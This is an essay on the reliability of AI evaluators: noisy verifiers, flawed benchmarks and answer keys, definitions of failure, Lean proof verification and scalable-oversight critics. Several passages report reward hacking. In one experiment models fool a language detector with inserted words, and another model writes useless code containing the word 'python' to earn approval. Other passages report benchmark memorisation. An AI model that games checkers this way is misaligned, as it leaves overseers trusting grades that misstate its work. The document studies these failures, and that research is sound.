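Moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5 catches 30 more failures but discards 120 more correct answers. A reviewer can miss fewer failures and discard fewer correct answers at the same time only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

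Some automatic checkers reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a grader that accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker and an AI judge each marked 500 answers to mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while the AI judge often made both mistakes, wrongly rejecting 81 and wrongly accepting 168. One problem asked how likely it was that exactly four of seven islands held treasure, if each had a one-in-five chance. The model answered 0.028672, and the rule-based checker rejected this because the answer key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15,625.

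### Forty unfamiliar answers

An average rejection rate can hide which correct answers reviewers reject. Suppose 40 of 800 correct answers use a method the reviewers have never seen. If they reject 1% of the familiar answers and half of the unfamiliar ones, the overall rejection rate is only about 3.5%.

| Correct answers | Number | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 760 | 7.6 | 1% |
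| Unfamiliar method | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 800 | 27.6 | 3.5% |

The unfamiliar answers make up 5% of the correct work but just over 70% of the wrongful rejections. A developer who saw only the bottom row would probably be satisfied with the reviewers.

These numbers are invented, but Gupta and Joshi report a similar gap for an AI checker that worked without an answer key. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Hard problems differ from unfamiliar methods, but in both cases a checker has little to compare an answer with.

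### What the model learns from rejection

Suppose the developer trains the model to imitate the approved answers and repeats this several times. Each round multiplies the odds of the unfamiliar method by 0.50 / 0.99, or about one half, so after five rounds its share of the correct answers falls from 5% to about 0.17%. Little is lost if the familiar method works equally well. But if some problems can be solved only with the unfamiliar method, the model may stop solving them, and the reviewers will not notice the loss of answers they never approved.

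A model can also learn to avoid the rejection. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with deliberately faulty checkers. One checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark for equations. The models stopped using the mark and then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker, but later. Another checker rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

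Accepting wrong answers did much more damage in these experiments than rejecting correct ones. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write useless code and its accuracy ended near zero. But the models in the rejection experiments could always earn approval another way. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model could learn nothing in a domain where the checker rejected everything.

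Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure of how much a checker's verdicts can teach,

J = 1 − miss rate − wrongful rejection rate.

In theory, if reviewers' errors are random, the model learns at a speed proportional to J, the rate at which reviewers approve right answers minus the rate at which they approve wrong ones. If reviewers approve half of the right unfamiliar answers and half of the wrong ones, J is 0 for those answers, and the model cannot learn from the ratings which ones are right.

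Researchers have not settled whether wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances are worse at the same J. In one programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, against 20.8 with a sound checker. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that its results do not establish that wrongful acceptances are inherently more harmful. Wrongful rejections do measurable harm, though. Xu and colleagues, also cited in the survey, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation. A model trained with the corrected verdicts scored 54.46, compared with 51.82 without the corrections.

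### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Google estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing the program's move 37 in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind's chief executive recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. He writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position to win the game.

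Hassabis has a stake in the story, and the experts were less dismissive than it suggests. Google Arts & Culture quotes one commentator who said, "I think we're seeing an original move," while he double-checked his screens for an error. He noticed that the move was strange but did not yet know whether it was good. An evaluator who had to approve or reject it at that moment might well have rejected it.

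AlphaGo first learned from games between human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. This second stage reinforced whatever won, with no human judging the moves. Training on commentators' ratings would probably have taught it to avoid move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, which some commentators first thought was a mistake.

AlphaGo also made real mistakes. In the fourth game, according to WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), it answered Lee's unexpected move 78 with an error. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate dropped only at move 87, and AlphaGo lost. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that seemed to be an error but may have been an inventive idea. AlphaGo won that game narrowly, but this does not settle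 whether the move was good, because a player can win in spite of a bad move.

### Tests that accept only one solution

SWE-bench gives an AI model a bug report from a real software project and asks for a fix, which is checked with hidden tests. These tests come from the programmers who originally fixed the bug, so the tests sometimes check for that particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that overly specific tests could reject correct solutions. To remove tasks with such problems, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024 and kept 500.

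OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description never mentioned.

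One task asked for a tool to recognize type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name for the function would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. Still, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass, a perfect programmer who had never seen the original fixes would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Some models had evidently seen the fixes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a setting, remembered from release notes, that the tests required but the task description omitted. Tests that reject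 correct work can therefore reward models for memorizing.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. One review, in which AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final judgment, counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

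Some broken tasks can let incomplete fixes pass instead of rejecting correct ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human engineers most often blamed tests that were too lax. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, they passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Tests that underrate a model can also be a safety problem. OpenAI uses such test results when it decides whether to release a model. If evaluators wrongly reject a model's answers, its developer may believe that the model cannot do something dangerous, take fewer precautions, and miss a failure.

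### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys have a similar effect, because a model loses the point for giving the right answer. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, examined the chemistry and biology questions and reported in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* that about 30% of the answers conflicted with published research. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18%.

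In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the whole exam. They confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many revisions only repaired the explanation attached to a correct answer. On the text questions where the question or the answer had been wrong, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% after the revision, and on all the text questions it rose from 33% to 43%.

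One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects piece by piece. The question asked how often the first model would accept the drafts if the two models were the same. According to the answer key, it would sometimes reject them because computer chips introduce small numerical differences, but the correct theoretical answer is that it would always accept them.

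The gains may overstate how many correct answers the old key rejected. Some original questions were ambiguous or missing information, so they had no clearly correct answer. The reviewers also saw several AI models' attempts, which may have biased the new key toward answers that models tend to give. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs and other experts made the final decision, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

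Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, and many of those were wrong too. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the collection. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcement, says that scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar. The wrong answer keys had lowered all the models' scores to a similar degree, so comparing models would have revealed little of this error, even though the scores understated how much mathematics AI could do.

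Evaluators can also use published theorems as an answer key, and they will reasonably suspect the AI first when it disputes one. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, reports using AI to check a few dozen papers in his areas of research. The AI flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. One was his own paper, where a former student had already noticed the same problem. In some of the others, a theorem had a counterexample as stated.

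His test was small, he judged the results alone, and he does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Still, anyone scoring the AI against the published papers would have counted all five valid objections as errors.

### Why suspicion is often reasonable

An unfamiliar answer is usually more likely to be wrong than a familiar one, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right in an original way. Suppose 120 of the 200 wrong answers and 40 of the 800 correct ones look unfamiliar. Then only 25% of the 160 unfamiliar answers are right. By the earlier formula, a reviewer who can't learn anything more about them should reject them all unless a missed failure is less than a third as bad as a wrongful rejection.

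Rejecting unfamiliar answers becomes a mistake when the model improves. If its next version produces 120 unfamiliar answers that are right and 40 that are wrong, a reviewer who still rejects them all will discard three right answers for every wrong one. The reviewer can't easily notice the change, because rejected answers are seldom checked again.

Research on human work suggests that reviewers mark down novelty itself. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied a competition for medical research grants and found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. This finding applies only partly to AI answers, many of which are already right or wrong when the reviewer reads them. Grant reviewers judge plans whose results nobody knows, so their caution may have been correct.

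*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes preferred a human forecaster even when the program had done better. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Neither paper studied fluent chatbots. Reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted polished errors, which suggests that distrust of AI offers little protection when an answer looks ordinary, though reviewers may still distrust answers that look odd.

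### Telling a new method from a mistake

Reviewers do best with a test that doesn't depend on how the answer was produced. Winning at Go is such a test, since it doesn't matter whether a commentator liked the moves. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved problems chosen so that a program can check the result without following the method. For example, if an AI system claims a faster way to split large numbers into their prime factors, the program can multiply the factors together. Epoch concedes that this biases the set toward problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, and that a system could factor every test number without having a method that works in general. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 other open problems for which a program checks the proofs.

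An independent test also has to be broad enough to accept different correct solutions. The SWE-bench tests didn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but they checked a function's name as well as its behavior. A reviewer could catch this by running the test on several correct solutions that different people wrote in different ways. If the test rejects any of them, it is too narrow.

When no such test exists, the reviewer can ask for a derivation. A concrete counterexample is the easiest to check. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if he is told a lemma fails when n is 2, he can verify this in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. A long argument is less reliable evidence, because the reviewer has to follow all of it, and training on approval can make arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Some systems cannot give a derivation. AlphaGo could output only an estimate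 of its chance of winning, and in the fourth game that estimate stayed high for several moves after the mistake.

A farmer who doubts an AI system's odd watering schedule can try it on one field without needing an explanation of it. But a small trial can miss failures. If a method fails one time in ten, there is a 12% chance that 20 trials will all succeed, and it takes 44 trials to bring that chance below 1%. A trial also cannot reveal harm that appears only after years or at large scale, as with leaded gasoline.

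These checks cost money, so a developer has to decide which rejected answers to recheck. Suppose reviewers reject 108 of the 120 unfamiliar wrong answers and 20 of the 40 correct ones. Sending all 128 to an expert at $10 each costs $1,280, or $64 for every correct answer recovered. That is expensive for a lease summary but cheap for a new proof or drug. Xu and colleagues kept the expense down by using a small AI model to recheck only the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. Such a model can recover correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones that the first checker had rejected.

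## What counts as a failure when no human can judge the output

For some outputs, no small trial or independent test could settle whether they are right. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, which would take about 24 working years to read at ten seconds a line.

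If a failure is an output that falls short of what people wanted, whether or not anyone notices, then some standard other than people's noticing must determine what counts as a failure. For a lease summary, the standard is the lease. It is less obvious what the standard could be for a proof that nobody can read, or for advice on a moral question.

### Five accounts of failure

On the simplest account, an output is a failure if the evaluators reject it. Anyone can apply this standard, and training on ratings already does, but it rules out missed failures by definition. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers with three minutes approved answers that people without a time limit had found to be wrong. By this standard, those answers were successes. A company could also eliminate its failures by telling its evaluators to approve everything.

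Another possibility is that an output is a failure if it conflicts with a fact, or breaks a specification, that holds regardless of what anyone believes. A false proof is then a failure even if every mathematician accepts it. But someone has to choose the specification, and an output that meets it can still let people down, as Wentworth's fusion generator did. For some requests, there is also no fact that determines whether an output is a failure.

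On a third account, an output is a failure if people would reject it given enough time, all the relevant knowledge and good help. This goes further than asking a user of a flattering chatbot for a second rating after some reflection, because it also removes the user's ignorance. Nobody can run the full experiment, and its result may depend on who helps. Two people who start with the same opinion could reach different verdicts if they had different honest helpers. Defining good help as help that leads people to the right verdict would be circular.

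An output could also count as a failure if it leads to worse results than another available output would have. The main objection is that results depend partly on luck. If a doctor recommends an operation that saves 95% of patients and the patient dies, the recommendation was still sound. Judging the recommendation by its average result over many patients removes the luck, but the evaluator may be unable to check the probabilities that determine the average.

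Finally, an output could count as a failure if it fails a checking procedure that people have good reason to trust, such as a clinical trial or a set of software tests. But these procedures can pass bad outputs and reject good ones. When the SWE-bench tests rejected correct code for using a different function name, OpenAI's engineers blamed the tests, so they must have been judging the tests by some other standard.

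All five accounts give the same result in easy cases. If a chatbot claims that 91 is prime, an evaluator with a calculator would reject it, the claim is false because 91 = 7 × 13, anyone who thought about it longer would reject it, people who relied on it would make mistakes, and a program would flag it. The accounts give different results when the evaluator cannot see the flaw.

### The same test on four outputs

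Suppose evaluators approve each of these outputs:

- A 900-page proof of a true theorem, in which a step on page 611 does not follow and nobody could repair it.
- A hay fever drug that gives one patient in 1,000 a fatal liver disease after ten years. The trial followed 3,000 patients for two years.
- A recommendation that a city cap its rents. Rents fall for current tenants, and builders put up fewer new homes.
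- Advice to a woman to move her father into a care home against his wishes, because she is exhausted.

| Is it a failure because... | Proof | Drug | Rent cap | Care home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| evaluators reject it? | No | No | No | No |
| it breaks a fact or specification? | Yes | Yes, if the specification covers long-term safety | Its predictions might | Philosophers disagree |
| people would reject it with more time, knowledge and help? | Yes | Yes | Some would | Perhaps |
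| it leads to bad results? | Perhaps not, since the theorem is true | Yes | Depends on how people weigh tenants against newcomers | Depends on what counts as bad |
| it fails a trusted procedure? | Only if someone runs a proof checker | No, it passed the trial | There is no such procedure | There is no such procedure |

If the proof is flawed but the theorem is true, the error may never cause anyone trouble, so judging by results can miss it. The drug's failure shows up in results, but only after a decade, and more careful evaluators could not have found the deaths in a two-year trial. A reactor vessel that turns brittle after thirty years poses the same problem, except that the first accident might be very large.

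The rent cap raises a factual question and a question of values. Economists can investigate whether the cap reduced building, and the AI's forecast could be wrong whatever anyone thinks. But a current tenant and someone looking for a first home could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the trade-off was worth it.

The care home advice depends even more on a judgment of this kind. Moral realists think some moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes. If they are right, the advice, like the proof, could be wrong without anyone ever finding out. Other philosophers think moral judgments express attitudes, or that their truth depends on what people would endorse after reflection. On the reflective view, once the woman and everyone else have thought it through, there is no further fact for them to miss. Developers face the same practical difficulty whichever side is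 right, because neither side can supply a gold label.

Moral advice can still fail in ways that don't depend on the dispute. The advice might rest on a false claim about the father's diagnosis, or ignore the woman's statement that a carer could come to the house. The chatbot might also tell the father that his daughter has no right to move him. A rater who saw all the material could catch each of these failures.

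The working definition of failure applies in all four cases, but what people want differs between them. People want a proof to give a valid argument, so logic determines whether it fails. Where no independent fact exists, the best remaining standard is the verdict people would reach after reflection, though that standard is vague. Rejection by evaluators and failing a trusted procedure are evidence of failure, but neither makes an output a failure by itself.

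### What a proof checker checks

Mathematics offers the best case for trusting a procedure, because it has an exact definition of proof. Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that about a hundred years ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Spelling out every step takes so long that Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has ever submitted an article that strictly follows this definition.

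Computers can spell out a proof in full and check it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s. A person or an AI system writes a formal statement of the theorem and instructions for proving it, and Lean turns the instructions into a complete, explicit proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that every step obeys Lean's rules and that the whole proof establishes exactly the formal statement. The kernel checks only the finished steps, so a muddled or dishonest author can't get a bad proof accepted by sounding convincing. This process is called *formal verification*.

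Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most of the mathematics in Lean rests on three: two statements that imply each other count as equal, one may pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one may treat equivalent objects as a single object. The list also shows whether a proof relies on "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author assume a result and prove it later. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an audit rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs that Lean had processed without an error, because they relied on this placeholder. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that the gap can be many steps below the main theorem, so a reader has to check everything the theorem depends on.

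The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the claim that 5 − n is at least 0 for every whole number n from 0 upward is false, because 5 − 6 is −1. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and subtraction there stops at zero, so 5 − 6 equals 0 and a careless translation of the claim can be proved in Lean. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other translation errors, such as leaving out an assumption, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. The conditions may also be impossible to meet, in which case the theorem is true but applies to nothing.

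People therefore still have to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult result in computer science. The project team and an author of the original paper then checked the main theorem and traced its definitions down to Lean's basic building blocks.

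### A verified theorem next to an unverified paper

A company can release a correct Lean proof together with a written paper that the Lean proof does not support. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the code.

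Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code often proves something weaker than the paper claims. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows that the main theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the code does not guarantee the paper's argument.

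In one school-level example, ChatGPT received a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the true value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance of the proof as approval of the original argument would have missed a failure.

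Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers every possible text, including arbitrarily ambiguous ones, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing one lemma with its Lean version. The practical danger is that a mathematician may build on a lemma from the paper that no checker has examined. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined ten earlier results, treats the AI's argument, the written manuscript and the Lean certificate as separate evidence because each bears on a different question.

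### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts. According to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they claim full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics, and 162 of the manuscripts come with Lean code as verification. People have to judge the other 560 (78%) by reading them, which would take more than eleven working years at an assumed 40 hours each. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that, according to OpenAI, its models spent an average of three hours on each result. He objects to treating the problems as solved on the day of release.

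According to DeMillo and Lipton, OpenAI withdrew or revised several manuscripts soon afterward because of errors, and expert referees are now reportedly screening selected ones. People caught some failures, but that gives little indication of how many remain.

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared their proofs with those in Mathlib, the main shared library of human-written Lean mathematics. Proofs often state intermediate claims so that they can reuse them, but 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. Where proving a repeated piece once and reusing it could shorten a proof, OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible reduction in length and Mathlib's achieved 73%. Automatic tools account for some of this difference, since the figures were 55% and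 86% for proofs that don't use them. OpenAI's proofs are valid, but the padding makes them harder to read.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, published a four-page note and the Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, for four reasons. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement, which was already part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves that statement and not a similar one. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

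*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians wrote a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib the year before, so neither Claude nor Alpöge could make the problem easier by choosing how to state it. According to Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code's 175,187 modules compiled without errors and the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. One independent checker went through the entire proof in less than half an hour.

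People can be very confident that the classical hypothesis is true without yet understanding why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields Medalist James Maynard, who was "super excited" but also a little disappointed that an AI system had produced the result. Maynard pointed out that mathematicians do not yet have a complete understanding of the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of December 4, 2026, the institute welcomed the announcement but expected the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous, and it announced no decision about the prize.

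That understanding may come sooner than expected for a proof of 17 million lines. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines. If the report is right, reading the proof at ten seconds a line would take about five weeks instead of 24 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still examining that draft, and Datta reports that Masullo called it incomplete.

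### Whether a proof needs readers

Mathematicians and computer scientists argued about machine-checked proofs long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. They read a proof, criticize it, generalize it and use it in their own work, and the proofs that survive become part of mathematics. The three thought that long formal proofs about computer programs would never go through this process, because nobody would want to read them.

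DeMillo and Lipton's 2026 sequel applies the argument to OpenAI's manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution. They first ask who checks the definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. This is true of a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. A checker that followed an eighteenth-century definition of a solid could not have tested whether the definition was a good one.

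This objection is strong when an AI system writes its own definitions, but much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had examined its formal statement before the proof appeared. Machine checking still depends on a social process, but people have to review only a few pages of definitions, not millions of lines of proof.

DeMillo and Lipton also ask how we can know that a proof checker is correct. They report that in the summer of 2026 Lean's kernel, the software that checks its proofs, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. An independent checker called nanoda also missed the error. Accepting even one contradiction would be serious, because any statement can be proved from it.

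Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, agrees that AI models found unusually many bugs in proof checkers that year, but he writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and he counts 36. They also built some with proofs of their own correctness. Breitner wrote one of these, con-leche, and it accepted the Riemann proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof about con-leche shows that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

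The regress doesn't end there, since a computer also checked the proof about con-leche, and the nanoda case shows that separate checkers can miss the same error. But anyone who doubts the Riemann result on these grounds has to suppose that many checkers share an unnoticed fault and that this proof happens to depend on it. Human refereeing has no comparable protection. Castillo-Ramirez checked papers in his own field and found published theorems that have counterexamples.

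DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that an unreadable verified proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not, and that a text nobody can learn from does not function as a proof. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng makes a similar complaint in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, comparing the result to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and calling it mountaineering.

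Knowing only whether a conjecture is true can be valuable, though. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, and its guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broader conjecture that Alpöge also claims to have proved. A user of that test needs to know that the conjecture is true but doesn't need to understand the proof. DeMillo and Lipton answer that mathematicians already use such results conditionally. That is true, but an engineer who needs a guarantee cannot rely on a conditional result.

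Much of this dispute concerns what people want from a proof. Alpöge's code certifies that the hypothesis is true, but it has not yet succeeded as an explanation, and the machine checks cannot show whether it will.

### Trusting an expert who cannot be checked

Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority", since he has not convinced himself of them. The philosopher John Hardwig defended such appeals in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that a person who has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe a claim also has good reason to believe it, even without understanding the expert's evidence. He also argued that someone who insisted on working everything out alone would often end up with worse beliefs. He pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, whose experiment required more time and more kinds of expertise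 than any one of them had.

In Hardwig's examples, some person or group holds the evidence at the end of the chain. With the Riemann proof, nobody holds all of it in that sense, but people do have evidence about the checkers, which are programs that experts can read and rewrite. That seems enough to make believing the proof reasonable. When an AI system proposes a drug without a derivation, users have no similar evidence and must decide how far to trust the system itself.

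Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) examines how a layperson could decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. The layperson can use five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two experts' qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments help a layperson who can follow them. A layperson who can't may still notice which expert answers objections better, but Goldman warned that a smooth performance can reflect style more than knowledge. AI makes this evidence much weaker because, as Tao observed, good writing no longer distinguishes good mathematics from bad. A step the layperson can check, such as a counterexample, is still as useful as before.

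Agreement among AI models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that learned from similar text and similar ratings probably share many mistakes, as human raters do. Agreement among the Lean checkers is stronger evidence because different people wrote them in different languages, although the Collatz case shows that they are not fully independent.

Test scores are a rough equivalent of qualifications for an AI system, but they are only as reliable as the tests and their answer keys. A high average is also weak evidence that the system answered a user's particular question correctly. For the most difficult questions, there may be no one better qualified than the system to judge it.

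An AI system isn't paid, but its developer has financial interests. International Business Times reported that Anthropic became a public company in the same week as the Riemann announcement, so its employee's claim deserved the scrutiny it got. Users also know something about a model's biases without knowing its motives, because training on ratings favors answers that people like. This evidence is still useful when no human can judge the output, but users can only use it to decide when to be suspicious.

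Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence. A layperson cannot judge an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. AI systems can quickly build such records on questions whose answers can soon be checked. But even a long run of right answers may not reveal rare failures, and it is weaker evidence about other kinds of questions. A record on two-year drug trials does not show whether the system can predict a death in the tenth year. Developers also replace their models often, so the record may belong to a system that no longer exists.

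For the woman deciding about her father, a track record is hard even to define. She could find out whether earlier users were content, but flattery can also make users content with bad advice. The chatbot's arguments are more useful to her than they would be in number theory, because she can understand every reason it gives, ask it the same question from her father's side, and ask someone who knows them both what it left out.

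## Ways to help evaluators, and where they stop working

Evaluators can use AI systems to help them judge AI outputs. Someone using an AI's answer to make a decision could ask a second AI system what the first one left out, and a developer could give every rater the same help. This is the main objection to the argument that only noticed failures get fixed. If AI systems improve at finding faults as fast as they improve at everything else, they could point out the failures that people now miss.

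*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. Most of them replace a hard judgment with an easier one, and they stop working when the easier judgment is also too hard or leaves out something that matters.

### Critics

A critic is an AI model that looks for faults in another model's output. Without one, a reviewer checking a summary of a twelve-page lease has to compare it with the whole lease. If a critic reports that the summary gives the notice period as two months but clause 14 requires three, the reviewer only has to read clause 14. This method depends on faults being easier to confirm than to find. If the critic reports that the law forbids clause 9, a reviewer who isn't a lawyer may be unable to tell whether that's true.

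*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In a second version, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the answer and why. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers.

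| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairs, the judge's miss rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected about as many correct answers as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer itself much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarize. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave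 most of the benefit.

The judges in this experiment were AI models. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported faults that did not exist. A critic that reports nothing can also mislead a reviewer who takes this as approval.

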